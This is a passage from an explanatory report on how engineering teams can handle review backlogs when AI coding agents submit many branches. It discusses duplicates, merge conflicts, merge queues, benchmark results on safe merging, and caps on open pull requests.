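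*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a tool that reports this kind of fault when a test passes on the original code and on each branch separately but fails on the merged version.

Other branches duplicate each other. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 562 rejected agent-written pull requests and found that maintainers had closed 142 (25%) because another pull request already covered the work. A team may also create overlap on purpose by giving several agents the same task and keeping the best attempt.

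Suppose 30 branches arrive in a day at the team that can review 20.

| Kind of branch | Branches | Reviews if read separately | Reviews if grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated changes | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three tasks, each done twice by accident | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two tasks with four rival attempts each | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A chain in which each branch needs the one before | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two branches that fail only in combination | 2 | 2 | 3 |
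| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 |

For each set of rival attempts, a reviewer compares test results and summaries, which takes half as long as a review, and then reviews only the winner. The pair that fails when combined needs an extra review of the two together, so grouping sometimes adds work. The chain still needs five reviews, but if the reviewer starts at the beginning and rejects the first branch, the other four need no review and the total falls to 19.

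A team with 22 arrivals a day would need about 17 reviews a day if it could save the same proportion. Its backlog would stop growing, and the mean time would be about a third of a day by the earlier formula. Most teams would probably save less. Maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests in the collection that Ehsani and colleagues sampled from, so if their figure for duplicates holds for the rest, duplicates make up only about 7% of the total.

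Finding the groups automatically is difficult. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of the pairs had no file in common. Some of those may have been duplicates that solved the same problem in different files, and others may have been separate tasks with similar names. Recording the task number and any dependencies when an agent starts work is more reliable.

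Conflicts in the text are much easier to find because Git can try the merge. In Subramanian and colleagues' records, a trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds and less than half a second in 95% of cases. The 30 branches form 435 pairs, so checking them all should take a few minutes at most. The researchers also built models to predict which pairs would conflict, but concluded that a team should check every pair when the check is this fast.

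### What a merge queue checks

A merge queue is a program that tests each approved change together with the changes ahead of it and merges it only if the tests pass. It can therefore catch the `reset_window()` mistake if one of the branches includes a test of how long the limit lasts.

*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the queue at Uber, which handles tens of thousands of changes a month. Instead of waiting for the results of earlier changes, the system tests each change against several possible outcomes of those ahead of it at once. If changes A, B and C may affect one another, C might land after both A and B, after only A, after only B, or after neither, so it has four possible builds. The number doubles with each further change ahead, so the system runs only the builds it is likely to need.

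In a merge queue, a small change can get stuck behind a large one whose tests take hours. Uber lets the small change go first if its tests give the same result with and without the large one. After improving how the system predicts build times and chooses builds, Uber cut its use of test resources by about 53% and the 95th-percentile waiting time by 37%. These waits come after approval, so a faster merge queue doesn't shorten the wait for a human reviewer.

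A combination of branches can pass the queue's tests and still be unsafe to merge. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 581 pull requests written for 18 real repositories and arranged in queues of 32 or 33. The queues included duplicates, dependencies, groups that had to merge together, and combinations that broke the program in ways the public tests missed. The task was to safely merge as many pull requests as possible. Three simple queue programs that relied on the public tests all scored zero for safe delivery of a whole queue.

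AI models that could read the code did somewhat better. On the main score, which gives credit for each related group handled safely, the best model reached 66.6%, compared with 53.1% for the best queue program. But 226 of the 324 model runs (70%) ended with an unsafe merge, and only eight delivered the best possible result. Scores rose to between 77.5% and 99.1% when the models were told how the pull requests were related, so finding those relations was much of the difficulty. Xiong and colleagues deliberately included many difficult combinations in these queues, and failures should be less common in ordinary ones.

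A merge queue also can't check whether anyone wants a change. Two duplicate changes can both pass, and so can a feature that the maintainers would have refused.

### Limits at the source

The remaining option is to send people less to review. Jarmak recommends limiting how much work enters the system, with a separate limit for each scarce resource. Reviewers' attention would then have its own limit, however many agents the company can afford to run. When the queue is full, the system should refuse new work openly, drop the least important class first, or show each item's position and age. It should also signal agents to stop starting tasks. A separate queue for each repository stops one busy project from taking all the reviewers.

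Repeated attempts also need a limit. If 16 new branches arrive each day and 30% of reviews send a branch back for another review, the team needs 16 / 0.7, or about 23, reviews a day, which overloads a team with capacity for only the new branches. Jarmak takes these recommendations mainly from computing clusters and the advice of engineers who run large services. These sources support the general approach, but none measured it on human code review.

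**Caps on open branches.** In June 2026, GitHub began to let maintainers limit how many pull requests a user without write access may have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). In August, it extended the setting to whole organisations (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit, but drafts don't, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The evidence that the limits work is praise from three projects, with no figures for waiting times or defects. A company's own engineers usually have write access, so the company would need to enforce its own cap. That would limit how many branches wait, whereas RADAR's daily caps limit how much one runbook can do in a day.

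Developers in the *Level Up!* survey rated self-review before submission among the most helpful steps, but nobody has measured how much it shortens a queue. It also takes human time, though the owner may need less than a colleague would because they already know the task. A cap on how many branches each owner can have in the queue gives owners a reason to self-review, because a poor branch uses up one of their places.

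Some open-source projects now have explicit rules for AI-generated contributions, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). Of the 562 rejected pull requests studied by Ehsani and colleagues, 142 were duplicates, 99 failed automatic checks and 24 added features that maintainers didn't want. Rules requiring contributors to search for existing work, pass the checks and agree on a plan first might have stopped up to 265 of these (47%). The share of time saved would be smaller, since a maintainer can close an obvious duplicate in seconds. Another 228 were closed without any meaningful human review, so stopping them would have saved almost no reading.

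Plans also take time to read. If a plan takes five minutes to read and the finished change takes 30, reading plans saves time only when reviewers reject more than one plan in six. A team should therefore ask for plans when a task's scope is uncertain and skip them for routine work.

Agents should submit smaller changes. They often combine several jobs in one branch. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found more than one purpose in 39.9% of agents' pull requests and 12.2% of people's. In the sample in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that maintainers rejected for its size came from an agent. Smaller changes also conflict less often. Ogenrwot and Businge found conflicts in about 9.9% of pull requests with around two changed lines and nearly 30% of those with around 25.

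Splitting a change doesn't necessarily reduce conflicts. If a change with a 30% chance of conflict becomes four parts with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one part conflicts is 34% if the parts are independent. But the parts that don't conflict can still merge. A cap on the number of branches also encourages owners to put more into each one, so it works better with a limit on the size of each branch.

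### Do caps waste cheap agent output?

If 22 branches arrive each day and reviewers can read 20, two a day will go unreviewed with or without a cap on the queue. An agent may produce another branch for a few dollars, and that branch might be the best attempt, but a cap reduces the number reviewed only if it leaves reviewers with nothing to read during a quiet spell. The table applies the earlier model to a queue that turns new branches away when it is full.

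| Most branches open at once | Reviews per day | Turned away per day | Mean time until reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 0.16 days |
| 10 | 18.9 | 3.1 | 0.31 days |
| 20 | 19.7 | 2.3 | 0.67 days |
| 40 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 days |
| No cap | 20.0 | 0 | Keeps growing |

The objection is right about very tight caps, since a cap of five wastes 2.6 reviews a day. But a cap of 20 wastes only 0.3 and keeps the mean time below a day.

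Delaying the agents can slow work down more. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories and held back tasks that seemed likely to touch the same files as work in progress. This removed a median of 91.7% of the overlaps but increased the total time to finish the tasks by 65%. Running one task at a time removed all the overlaps but increased the total time by 167%. Many of the overlaps would have caused no conflict, so much of the delay was unnecessary.

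It is usually better to cap the number of branches waiting for human review and let agents keep working on drafts. If each attempt at a task has a 70% chance of being sound, and the attempts fail independently, three attempts have a 97% chance of including a sound one. Agents can test all three and submit the best, so the task takes only one place in the review queue. The gain depends on tests that can tell a sound attempt from a faulty one. Attempts by the same model may also share a mistake, which would lower the 97% figure.

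A full queue can still block an urgent fix that arrives late. To avoid this, the team can let a new branch replace the lowest-ranked waiting branch, which then returns to draft.
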